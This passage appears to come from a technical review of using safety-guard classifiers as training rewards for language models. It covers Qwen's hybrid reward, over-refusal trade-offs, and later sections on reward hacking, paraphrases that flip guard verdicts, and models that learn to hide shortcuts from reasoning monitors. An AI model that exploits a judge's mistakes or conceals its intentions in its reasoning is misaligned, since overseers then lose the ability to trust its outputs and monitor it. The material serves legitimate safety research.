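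The guard-only reward needs Qwen's filter, but under the hybrid reward the filter probably discards some useful prompts. Eight safe answers can still differ in helpfulness, so the model could learn from comparing them. Late in training, once a model answers safely 99.7% of the time, about 98% of groups of eight will contain only safe answers. The model can then learn almost nothing more from the guard-only reward, but it could still learn from the hybrid one.

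### The Qwen3-4B experiment

The Qwen team applied both rewards to Qwen3-4B, a chat model that can answer with or without written reasoning. The training prompts were all harmful and came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of direct requests and jailbreaks. After filtering, 13,700 prompts remained for training with reasoning and 6,700 for training without. The team used group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that limits how much the probability of a whole answer can change, instead of applying the limit to each token.

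The team tested the model on WildJailbreak's own test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. They graded it with WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, to avoid relying on the guard used to train it.

| Model | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without reasoning* | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
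| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |
| *With reasoning* | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% |
| Guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| Hybrid reward | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

The guard-only reward made the model almost perfectly safe by making it refuse. The hybrid reward raised safety by more than 33 points according to either judge, and the model refused less often than before training. According to Qwen3-235B, without reasoning the hybrid model was about as safe as the original model with CARE, the rollback system, and with reasoning it was clearly safer.

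The refusal figures are hard to interpret because the report doesn't separate refusals of harmful prompts from refusals of harmless ones. Most of the original model's refusals were probably justified. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B refused none of WildJailbreak's harmless test prompts.

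If the refusal rate covers the whole test set, the guard-only model must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts without reasoning and about half of them with reasoning, even if it refused every harmful one. If the rate covers only the harmful prompts, many developers might want a rate of 96%.

Qwen released the hybrid version as Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, according to FriendliAI's *Model Overview*. Its low refusal rate also reflects a choice about how a model should behave. Every training prompt was harmful and the reward penalised every refusal, so the model learned to answer safely even when most chat models would decline. This could help a user who asks about self-harm and needs support. A short refusal may be just as good for a request to forge a passport, but the hybrid reward would still penalise it.

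The team also measured general ability. The Arena-Hard v2 column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer on open-ended requests. The other columns show the percentage of correct answers in competition mathematics (AIME 2025), programming (LiveCodeBench v6) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Model | Arena-Hard v2 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
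| *Without reasoning* | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Guard-only reward | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Hybrid reward | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| *With reasoning* | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Guard-only reward | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Hybrid reward | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The guard-only model still solved mathematics and programming problems, and its Arena-Hard score fell by only one or two points, so it evidently didn't learn to refuse everything. Its refusals seem to have been limited mostly to prompts that looked risky.

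The Qwen team concludes that the hybrid model "retains high general capability". That holds without reasoning, where no score fell by more than a point. With reasoning, the GPQA score fell by 4.7 points and the AIME score by 2.1. The AIME drop is weak evidence of a loss, since it amounts to less than one of the competition's 30 problems. The GPQA drop is stronger evidence, especially as the guard-only model also lost 2.8 points. The training prompts included no science questions, so the reward didn't measure this ability. The team gives no error ranges, and a second training run might give a different result.

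### The guard's probability as the reward

Lee and colleagues also trained a model with GRPO to compare with their own method. They used the guard's probability that the answer was safe as a reward, calculated from its two label tokens as ShieldGemma's score is, and combined it with a reward for laying out the reasoning correctly. A continuous score can rank eight answers that a yes-or-no guard would all label safe, so fewer prompts leave the model with no training signal.

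However, the ranking may mean very little. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) points out that classifiers tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. Four safe answers might score 0.990, 0.992, 0.994 and 0.996. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these scores into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as for scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The model would then get a strong training signal from differences that could be noise in the guard.

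The score also does not discourage refusals. *InvThink* (2025) uses a similar reward, 1 minus the highest risk score from OpenAI's moderation classifier. One version of the reward subtracts 0.3 when the model refuses a prompt that the safety judge classifies as safe, so the penalty depends on the judge classifying the prompt correctly.

Lee and colleagues' own method uses the guard as a filter. It tells the model that a harmful prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then keeps the answers that Llama Guard 3 labels safe, and fine-tunes the model on them without the added instruction. The results for Qwen3-0.6B were:

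| Method | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| GRPO with the guard's probability | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered answers | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.5 |

The filter produced a safer model in about a seventh of the time. The instruction probably explains much of this result, because the guard rejected fewer than 5% of the answers to harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues made this comparison on only one very small model. They also note that their method needs a model that can already recognise harm, so a model with no safety training might still need reinforcement learning.

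### Different rewards for harmful and sensitive prompts

Wang and colleagues used a reward that depends on the prompt's label. A "sensitive" prompt is one that looks risky but is harmless. Qwen3Guard judges whether each answer is safe, and for sensitive prompts also whether it complies with the request. The formula gives these rewards:

| Answer | Harmful prompt | Sensitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
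| Safe and compliant | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe and compliant | 0 | 1.0 |

This fixes the hybrid reward's indiscriminate penalty, because refusing a harmful prompt now earns the full reward. The last row shows a flaw in the formula as written, which gives a higher reward to an unsafe answer to a sensitive prompt than to a refusal. Such answers should be rare if the prompts are harmless, but the rule depends on correct labels. For the question about opening a lock, the label would determine whether the model learns that refusing is as good as helping.

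In Adaptive Safe Context Learning, the model can look up written safety rules before answering. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples of this behaviour, then used reinforcement learning. The reward drops to 0 if the model invents a rule it has not looked up, and each faulty look-up subtracts 0.4.

| Qwen3-4B | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Over-refusal, five tests | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
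|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.7% | 6.0% | 3.2% | 19.8% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 96.0% | 16.3% | 13.6% | 47.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 6.0% |

Reinforcement learning removed most of the over-refusal that fine-tuning had caused. The five-test average ended where it began, but only because over-refusal fell sharply on OR-Bench-Hard. It rose on the other four tests and more than doubled on XSTest. The training prompts came partly from the OR-Bench collection, which may explain the difference. The test scores also came from Qwen3Guard, the same family of guards that supplied the rewards.

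The reward was not enough without the fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning without the examples or the rule look-up, the model scored more than 10 points lower on safety.

They also found that the model looked up rules more often than it needed to, so they tried subtracting 0.1 from the reward whenever it looked up rules for a sensitive prompt. In fewer than 50 steps, the model stopped looking up rules for these prompts. GRPO's method of calculating advantages can explain this, because it gives a small penalty a large effect when the rewards are otherwise equal. If half the answers in a group get 1.5 and the other half get 1.4, their advantages are +1 and −1, just as they would be for rewards of 1.5 and 0.

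*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found that a safety reward for harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward for harmless ones gave a better balance than a single preference score for both.

### Safety multiplied by helpfulness

Jiang and colleagues avoid labelling prompts by multiplying two scores:

reward = safety × helpfulness.

Suppose a refusal scores 0.99 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, dangerous instructions score 0.05 and 5, and a safe, useful answer scores 0.9 and 4. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.99, 0.25 and 3.6, so an answer has to be both safe and helpful to earn a high reward.

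The safety score comes from a model that takes a written policy as input. To make its scores reflect how serious a violation is, Jiang and colleagues wrote stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule. They trained the model to give a conversation a lower safety score under the stricter version.

They compared three sources for the safety score by training Mistral-7B-Instruct to follow custom policies, such as one for a film production company. These are averages over five policies, calculated from the paper's results for REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO:

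| Source of the safety score | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| Configurable reward model | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

Training with the configurable model produced the best combined score for every policy, mainly because the answers were more helpful. The resulting models were less safe than those trained with Llama 3.1. This can happen because the combined score multiplies safety by helpfulness. An answer with a safety of 0.8 and a helpfulness of 4.8 gets 3.84, slightly more than the 3.8 for an answer with 0.95 and 4. Extra helpfulness can therefore offset some harm, much as a very harmless answer can offset a harmful one under an average cost limit.

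Qwen caps the reward at −10 for any answer that the guard flags, so other rewards can't make up for the flag. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends treating safety as a hard limit whenever possible, since a penalty that other rewards can outweigh may be too weak.

The comparison also doesn't show whether graded scores caused the improvement. Llama Guard 3 is worse at following custom policies, so it would probably have been a poorer judge here even with perfectly graded scores. REINFORCE++ also helps when scores are graded, because it compares each answer with the whole batch instead of only with other answers to the same prompt. A tiny difference between answers to the same prompt therefore stays tiny.

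A general language model can score safety and helpfulness together. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses Qwen3-32B to give each answer to a safety prompt a single score for both, on a five-point scale. The developer doesn't have to choose a formula for combining separate scores, but no longer controls how much helpfulness counts relative to safety.

### Rewarding refusal without grading the answer

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of refusal phrases instead of a guard to judge answers. Each training prompt is labelled harmful or harmless, and software checks whether the final answer matches a phrase on the list. A refusal earns a bonus if the prompt is harmful and a penalty of the same size if it is harmless. The model also gets a reward for writing its safety reasoning and its answer in the required format.

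For harmless prompts, a separate model scores helpfulness, and answers above the group's average get an extra reward. Below-average answers aren't penalized, because penalizing a dull but acceptable answer would interfere with the safety reward.

Checking for phrases takes almost no compute. Zhang and colleagues report that fewer than 200 training steps made models refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, while general ability stayed the same or improved. A guard could still label the prompts beforehand.

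This reward has a weakness: it depends only on whether the response refuses. On a harmful prompt, a safe answer that points the user to help scores no higher than dangerous instructions. An answer that opens with a listed phrase and then gives the instructions might still earn the bonus. The reward also encourages the opposite behavior from Qwen's hybrid reward, which scores safe help above a refusal even when the prompt is harmful.

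### Whole answers or single tokens

A streaming guard's main advantage is speed, which matters little in training because no user is waiting. The reward needs only one verdict on a finished answer, and a complete-text guard usually gives a more accurate one. The hybrid reward also needs refusal detection, which Qwen's streaming variant lacks. Judging the reasoning and the answer separately, for eight answers to each of 13,700 prompts, would take only about four hours at 64 milliseconds per verdict.

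One verdict per answer doesn't identify which part was unsafe, though, and GRPO gives every token in the answer the same advantage. If a reply explains how locks work and then tells a burglar how to pick one, training discourages the harmless explanation as much as the instructions. This effect partly cancels out over many groups, because similar explanations also appear in safe answers, but the model needs more samples to learn which part was unsafe.

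The same problem arises when training models on mathematics. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) notes that a single final reward can't separate good answers from bad ones when they have the same correctness label. It describes an earlier method that scores every step, averages the scores and combines the average with the correctness of the answer. This separates answers better, but each answer still gets only one number, so training doesn't target the faulty step.

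Li and colleagues, who built the Streaming Content Monitor, tried using token scores for safety training. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers instead of having the model write new ones. Ordinary DPO makes the worse answer less likely as a whole. Li and colleagues weighted each of its tokens by the monitor's harm score, s_t:

score of the worse answer = γ × Σ s_t × log(new probability of token t / original probability).

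The constant γ sets the strength of the training. Training concentrates on the harmful words because a token with a harm score of 0.9 counts almost fully, while one with a score of 0.02 barely counts. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training, this method gave more harmless answers than ordinary DPO with about the same helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

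*Robust Critics* (2026) comes closer to a token-level reward. It rewards each token according to its marginal contribution, roughly how much the token changes a toxicity detector's score. On both ordinary and adversarial prompts, this worked better than dividing the reward equally among tokens or giving more of it to later ones.

It may be possible to get token weights from a guard that judges only complete answers. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) does this with a general reward model. It estimates d_t, how much the reward would rise if the model became more likely to write token t at that point. Solving the paper's optimisation problem gives each token a weight of

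w_t = T × exp(A × d_t / τ) / Σ exp(A × d / τ).

Here T is the number of tokens, A is the answer's advantage and τ controls how unequal the weights can be. Suppose a bad answer has three tokens with d values of 0, 0 and −2, and A = −1 and τ = 1. The weights are 0.32, 0.32 and 2.36, so most of the correction falls on the third token. The weights average 1, which keeps the overall strength of the update the same. The method needs access to the reward model's internals, so the weights could in principle come from an open guard but not from one available only as an online service.

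Probes could provide a reward with less compute than a guard model. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes on a model's internal state to reward the model for correcting made-up facts, but doesn't test them on harmful content.

Existing streaming guards are awkward to use as rewards for two reasons. First, Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained on labels that never switch back to safe after turning unsafe, so it would penalise a closing warning that burglary is a crime as heavily as the instructions before it. Rewarding changes in the score, as *Robust Critics* does, could reduce that problem. Second, Fang and colleagues reported that streaming guards tend to react to keywords. A guard that reads the complete text can recognise that a reply mentions a bomb only to explain a news story, but a token-level penalty on the word "bomb" could teach the model being trained to avoid it.

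## Whether a higher guard score means a safer model

Training against a guard usually raises the guard's score. Researchers disagree about whether the model also becomes safer.

One argument for trusting the score is that a guard can classify every answer in a training run within hours and applies the same standard throughout, which a changing group of human reviewers may not. Training with even an imperfect guard should make the model safer on average, as long as the guard passes safe answers more often than unsafe ones. If the gains are real, evaluators not used in the training should detect them too.

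Sceptics reply that reinforcement learning searches for whatever the guard rewards, including answers it misclassifies. A guard that misses 5% of unsafe answers on a test set may miss far more once a model has trained against it for thousands of rounds. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the improvement that the developer wanted. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports it in tasks unrelated to safety. As a model learned to write summaries, their true quality peaked early and then declined while the reward kept rising. In a test of sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong), reward and true performance rose together for a long time before they diverged, so an early check would have found nothing wrong.

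### What two outside evaluators found

The Qwen experiment can test this because the two models that graded the trained models, Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, did not supply the rewards. The table gives the share of replies each evaluator judged unsafe before and after training with the hybrid reward.

| | Unsafe, by Qwen3-235B | Unsafe, by WildGuard | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, before | 52.5% | 35.3% | 17.2 |
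| Without reasoning, after | 13.5% | 1.9% | 11.6 |
| With reasoning, before | 56.2% | 41.0% | 15.2 |
| With reasoning, after | 16.6% | 2.6% | 14.0 |

The share of unsafe replies fell sharply under both evaluators, and by at least 70% under Qwen3-235B, the stricter of the two. This is good evidence that the guard's score reflected a real improvement in safety.

After training without reasoning, WildGuard flags 11.6 points fewer replies than Qwen3-235B. That gap alone doesn't show reward hacking, because it was 17.2 points before training. But the narrowing doesn't rule out reward hacking either, because Qwen3-235B now flags only 13.5% of replies, so WildGuard can't flag 17.2 points fewer. The disagreement grew in relative terms, with WildGuard flagging about two-thirds as many replies as Qwen3-235B before training and only a seventh as many afterwards.

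Training may have removed blatantly harmful replies first and left borderline ones on which the evaluators had never agreed. Or the model may have learned to write harmful replies in a form that guards tend to classify as safe, in which case replies that only Qwen3-235B flags should have become more common. Without reasoning, their share of all replies fell from at least 17.2% to at most 13.5%. With reasoning, it was at least 15.2% before training and between 14.0% and 16.6% afterwards, so there was no clear change.

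These figures favour the innocent explanation, at least when the model answers without reasoning. However, WildGuard is only a stand-in. Qwen3Guard's mistakes matter most because it supplied the reward. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* plots Qwen3Guard's scores during training but doesn't compare them with human judgements of the same replies.

Qwen3-235B, the evaluator, is also not fully independent of the guard, because an earlier version of it was among the Qwen models that labelled the guard's training data. If both versions mistake the same kinds of unsafe replies for safe ones, the guard may have learned that error, the trained model may have exploited it, and the evaluation would have missed it. The true share of unsafe replies could then be higher than 13.5%. It could also be lower, since a strict evaluator may flag harmless replies.

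### How training finds a judge's mistakes

The harm from a guard's mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose two guards each miss 10% of unsafe answers, so they have the same recall and could have the same F1. The first misses them at random, so any kind of unsafe answer gets rewarded only a tenth of the time, and training discourages them all. The second catches every unsafe answer except those in legal language, which make up a tenth of the unsafe answers in the test set. Unsafe answers in legal language always get the full reward, so training makes them more common.

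Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied whether a developer can predict which mistake a model will exploit first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. Another language model judged each answer against a reference solution, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate checker recorded which answers were actually correct but did not affect the training.

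Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers picked 14 patterns of this kind and calculated the "exposure" of each before training:

exposure = N × p × a.

Here N is the number of answers the model writes per training step (256 in these runs), p is the share of its answers that follow the pattern, and a is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern. If the model uses a pattern in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts it 25% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.25, or 2.56 rewarded answers per step. If the model uses another pattern in 0.3% of its answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the exposure is only 0.69. The model should therefore exploit the 4% pattern first, although the judge is much worse at rejecting the rarer one.

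The starting model rarely wrote such answers (19 times in 174,760), so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples that included them. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares between runs so a pattern's frequency did not depend on how often the judge accepted it.

The model exploited at least one pattern in 12 of 36 runs with seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the model wrote most often in only two. The researchers also recorded predictions before ten further runs, and nine were right.

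A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. One judge was right 97.9% of the time but accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, and the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. A related judge was less accurate, at 93.3%, but accepted "{" on only 13% of problems, and the model exploited it in one of three runs.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. In a group of eight answers, an accepted answer has an advantage of

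√(7(1 − q) / 8q),

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts one answer in eight, that answer's advantage is 2.47. If it accepts six, each gets 0.54. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that the judge accepts is often the only one to earn a reward, so it has a strong effect on training.

### From mathematics to safety guards

Those judges graded mathematics, where a person can easily recognise a worthless answer. The result would carry over to a safety guard only if the guard's mistakes shared a pattern that the model could reproduce. The model would also have to write answers that fit the pattern already, at least occasionally, and those answers would have to receive a higher reward than the others to the same prompt.

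Safety guards do make mistakes that follow a pattern. PolyGuard, for example, missed most of the unsafe replies in one Arabic sample. Unsafe answers that the guard misses may also be much more common in the starting model's output than worthless answers were in the mathematics model's. If a guard wrongly passed 2% of the starting model's answers, a batch of 256 would contain about five rewarded mistakes. That is well above 1.92, the lowest exposure at which the model exploited a pattern in the 36 runs. The comparison holds only if the mistakes share a pattern, since five unrelated mistakes would not reinforce one another.

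Whether unsafe answers that the guard misses earn more than other answers depends on the reward. Under the guard-only reward, they can earn at most as much as a refusal. WildGuard judged 64.7% of Qwen3-4B's original replies safe, which is similar to the 61–67% of answers that the vulnerable judges accepted on easy mathematics problems, where the model did not exploit them. A model trained with the guard-only reward will probably learn to refuse long before it learns to deceive the guard.

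The hybrid reward carries more risk because it penalises refusals. It also gives a missed unsafe answer its full helpfulness score, which may be high because the answer does what the user asked. Suppose a model writes four answers to the question about a neighbour's lock:

| Answer | Hybrid reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, and the guard flags it | −10 | −1.36 |
| Refusal | −5 | −0.54 |
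| Safe and helpful | 3 | +0.78 |
| Unsafe, but the guard passes it | 5 | +1.11 |

In this group, training reinforces the missed answer most. The Qwen results give no clear sign that this happened on a large scale, but they come from one small model and one set of training prompts. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge similar limits in the mathematics experiment, which used a single small model and produced no exploitation within 300 steps in runs without the added examples. The experiment shows how a model comes to exploit a mistake, but not how often models exploit safety guards.

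### Verdicts on unfamiliar text

A guard that is accurate on familiar text may do much worse on the text that a newly trained model writes. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested this with paraphrases. They had a small language model reword chatbot replies and discard any version that changed the meaning, then scored the rest with two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. One guard rated "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 98% likely to be safe, but rated "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41% likely.

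At least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for under 1% of the replies a guard had confidently judged safe, but for 36–75% of those it had confidently judged unsafe, depending on the guard. Reversals from unsafe to safe are more worrying when the guard's score is used as a reward, because a model can raise its score from 0 to 1 by changing its wording.

The range of 36–75% is uncertain. Values such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that some guards had confidently flagged only a few replies. A guard also has several chances to fail, because a reversal on any one of the paraphrases counts. Some reversals may have corrected false alarms, since the original verdicts came from the guards themselves.

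Unusual styles caused more reversed verdicts for safe replies. When replies were rewritten as Shakespearean verse, legal prose, melodrama or pirate talk, Llama Guard 3 changed 6.5% of its confident "safe" verdicts to "unsafe", and Granite Guardian changed 18.9%. If such a guard's score were used as a reward in training, it would penalise some harmless answers for their style.

The weakest results come from replies to jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared labels from four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard, with 6,642 human labels. The replies came from four open chat models under five kinds of test. In many combinations of model and test, the judges did little better than chance.

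However, the sample was deliberately difficult. Another automatic judge had flagged every reply in it, so it contained none of the plain refusals that any guard can classify. The paper's counts and percentages contradict each other, but its chart of the human scores suggests that about 78% of the flagged replies were harmless. The results therefore show that a guard can be unreliable on replies selected using another judge's score, but they don't imply that guards are near chance on ordinary traffic. When training selects replies using a guard's score, those replies are reasonably comparable to the ones in this sample.

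The same experiment showed a form of reward hacking without any training. Some of the tests generate many replies and keep the one that a judge scores as most harmful. With enough attempts, the judge is likely to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one, so the reported success rates on these tests were much higher than the human labels supported. Reinforcement learning instead selects for replies that the guard judges safe, so it could accumulate false "safe" verdicts in the same way.

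A guard's inputs also change after deployment, as users adopt new slang or the main model is updated. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a guard whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal. The developer finds out only when someone labels recent traffic, perhaps weeks later.

Leong tested a warning system that measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a guard's latest 100 or 200 scores and a reference set of scores. For example, if 70% of the reference scores but only 40% of the recent scores are below 0.2, the gap at that point is 0.3. The system detected 86.8% of the changes that Leong introduced. Most of those changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the test measured how well the system detects a change in traffic, not how well it detects a loss of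 accuracy. On varied production traffic, the system gave 5.4 times as many false alarms until Leong recalibrated it.

Guards that reason before answering can also fail because their token limit is set too low. When Leong limited OpenAI's o3 to 16 tokens, it used them all on reasoning and never gave a valid score in 100 attempts. Software that replaces an empty result with a default score would hide this failure. In training, a default of "safe" would reward any answer long or confusing enough to make the guard run out of tokens, so a missing verdict should count as an error.

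### Scoring the model's private reasoning

Qwen's reward penalises unsafe reasoning even when the final answer is safe. The practical argument for this is that some products show the reasoning to users, and instructions for picking a neighbour's lock are harmful whether they appear in the reasoning or the answer.

The objection to penalizing a model's reasoning is that developers need honest reasoning to find out what the model is doing. A penalty might teach it to stop writing down its intentions without changing what it does. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to read another's reasoning during programming tasks. This could catch reward hacking far more effectively than checking only the model's actions and outputs. The monitor could even be the weaker model, as when GPT-4o monitored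 o3-mini.

Google found evidence of this by accident, as described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

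Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% is the fall in the frequency of terms related to hacking, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, there would have been 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone reading the reasoning would still have found most of the shortcuts, but would have missed about four times as many as before.

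In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, but the run was small and not part of any production model's training.

Google's penalty was for cheating on tasks, while Qwen's is for harmful content. A model that learns to leave lock-picking instructions out of its notes has removed something harmful, whereas a model that stops mentioning a shortcut has only hidden it. Qwen's reward doesn't distinguish removing harm from hiding it. If a model's notes consider how to pick the lock and then decide to suggest calling a locksmith, the guard may flag the notes, and the model loses its reward even though it made a good decision. If the notes are bland and the answer contains a harmful detail that the guard misses, the model keeps its reward.

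Leaving the reasoning out of the reward reduces the problem but may not remove it. A research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, describes small experiments in which penalising something in a model's output also suppressed it in the reasoning. For example, models penalised for admitting in their output that they had cheated also stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning.

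The Qwen team could have tested the effect of scoring the reasoning by training another copy of the model with a reward for the final answer alone, then comparing how many unsafe answers from each copy followed reasoning that gave no warning. If scoring the reasoning raised that number, developers would have to weigh reasoning with less unsafe content against less reliable monitoring. Until someone measures this for a guard reward, the safer choice is to hide the reasoning from users, score only the final answer, and use a guard on the reasoning only to alert people.

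### Remedies and the failures they address

A second guard can reveal that a model has learned the first guard's peculiarities, and works best when it has a different developer, base model and source of labels. Wang and colleagues had no such check, so their results could include gains that another guard would not confirm. The second guard must also play no part in training decisions. A developer who trains 20 versions and releases the one that the second guard rates safest is selecting for that guard's mistakes too.

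Human review is needed to catch mistakes that all the automatic evaluators share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends correcting a reported attack success rate using the judge's precision. If a judge reports that 60% of attacks succeeded and people confirm only half of those cases, the corrected rate is 30%. After a model is trained against a guard, reviewers should concentrate on replies that the guard passed, since the model could have exploited the guard's mistakes in those replies.

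This doesn't take many labels. If people read 300 randomly chosen replies that the guard passed and find nothing unsafe, the true rate of unsafe replies among those it passed is probably below 1%. If they find 30 unsafe ones, the rate is probably between 7% and 14%. In Qwen's experiment, reviewers could have started with the replies on which the two evaluators disagreed. There were at least 232 of these if the rates cover the 2,000 harmful test prompts. Human labels also have errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers checked 90 labels from hired reviewers and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

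Other remedies change the reward itself. Beigi and colleagues compared several of them using Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how often the model gave in to users who were wrong, how long its summaries were, and how often it cheated on programming tests.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Summary length (tokens) | Cheating on code | Helpfulness in the sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 44.8 |
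| No remedy | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% | 70.1 |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 66.9 |
| Reward model retrained on known exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 70.4 |
| Auditor that reduces suspicious rewards | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 78.6 |

An ensemble helps with mistakes peculiar to one model. If three guards each miss 10% of unsafe answers independently, and an answer must pass all three, only 0.1% get through. If all three miss the same answers, 10% still get through. Requiring an answer to pass every guard also adds up their false alarms, because any one guard can reject a safe answer. The ensemble in the table is less strict, since it averages its members' scores. It prevented about half of the rise in sycophancy but less than a third of the rise in cheating. A related method looks for disagreement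 between reward models, and Beigi and colleagues attribute its weakness to shared biases in the training data.

Retraining the guard addresses the change in the model's writing. The developer collects new answers, has people correct the guard's verdicts on them, and trains the guard on the corrected verdicts. In Beigi and colleagues' test, retraining on exploits that another model had found worked better than the ensemble on every measure of exploitation. They argue that retraining once is a temporary fix, because the model can eventually find a way around the new version. Lyu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they blocked the first pattern a model exploited, the model exploited a different one 10 to 20 steps later.

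To reduce sensitivity to wording, Pinneri and Louizos retrained guards to give all paraphrases of a reply similar scores. Using the average score as the target made the guards consistent but less accurate, because they learned to label nearly everything safe. The researchers instead chose a target that leaned towards the lower safety scores in most cases. This cut Llama Guard 3's average rate of reversed verdicts from 44.5% to 24.7% and raised its accuracy on BeaverTails by two points. The benefits did not fully extend to unfamiliar styles, where the share of confident "safe" verdicts that were reversed rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 3 and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian.

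The best results in Beigi and colleagues' comparison came from a small classifier called an auditor. One model practises exploiting the reward model, and the auditor learns to recognise its exploits from the reward model's internal state. In later training, the developer uses the adjusted reward

new reward = reward × A^γ,

where A is the auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine and γ sets the severity. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%. This formula would backfire with Qwen's hybrid reward, because shrinking a reward of −10 towards zero makes it better. A developer would first have to shift the scale so that all rewards were positive.

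These were general reward models, not safety guards. The auditor needs access to the reward model's internals and must be trained on relevant exploits. Auditors trained on sycophancy or summary length detected cheating on code only slightly better than chance.

An audit of the starting model can find the most likely exploits before training spreads them. Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 sample answers per starting model, about 5% of the number in one training run. To adapt the method to a guard, a developer would collect the starting model's answers to risky prompts and have people label a sample of those that the guard passes. The developer would then group the mistakes by language, tone or topic, and multiply how often the model writes each kind by how often the guard passes it. The kinds of mistake with the highest products should go into the guard's training data first.

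The audit predicts only the first exploit. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, another exploit later replaced the first, usually one that the judge accepted even more often. A developer would therefore need to repeat the audit with fresh answers during training.
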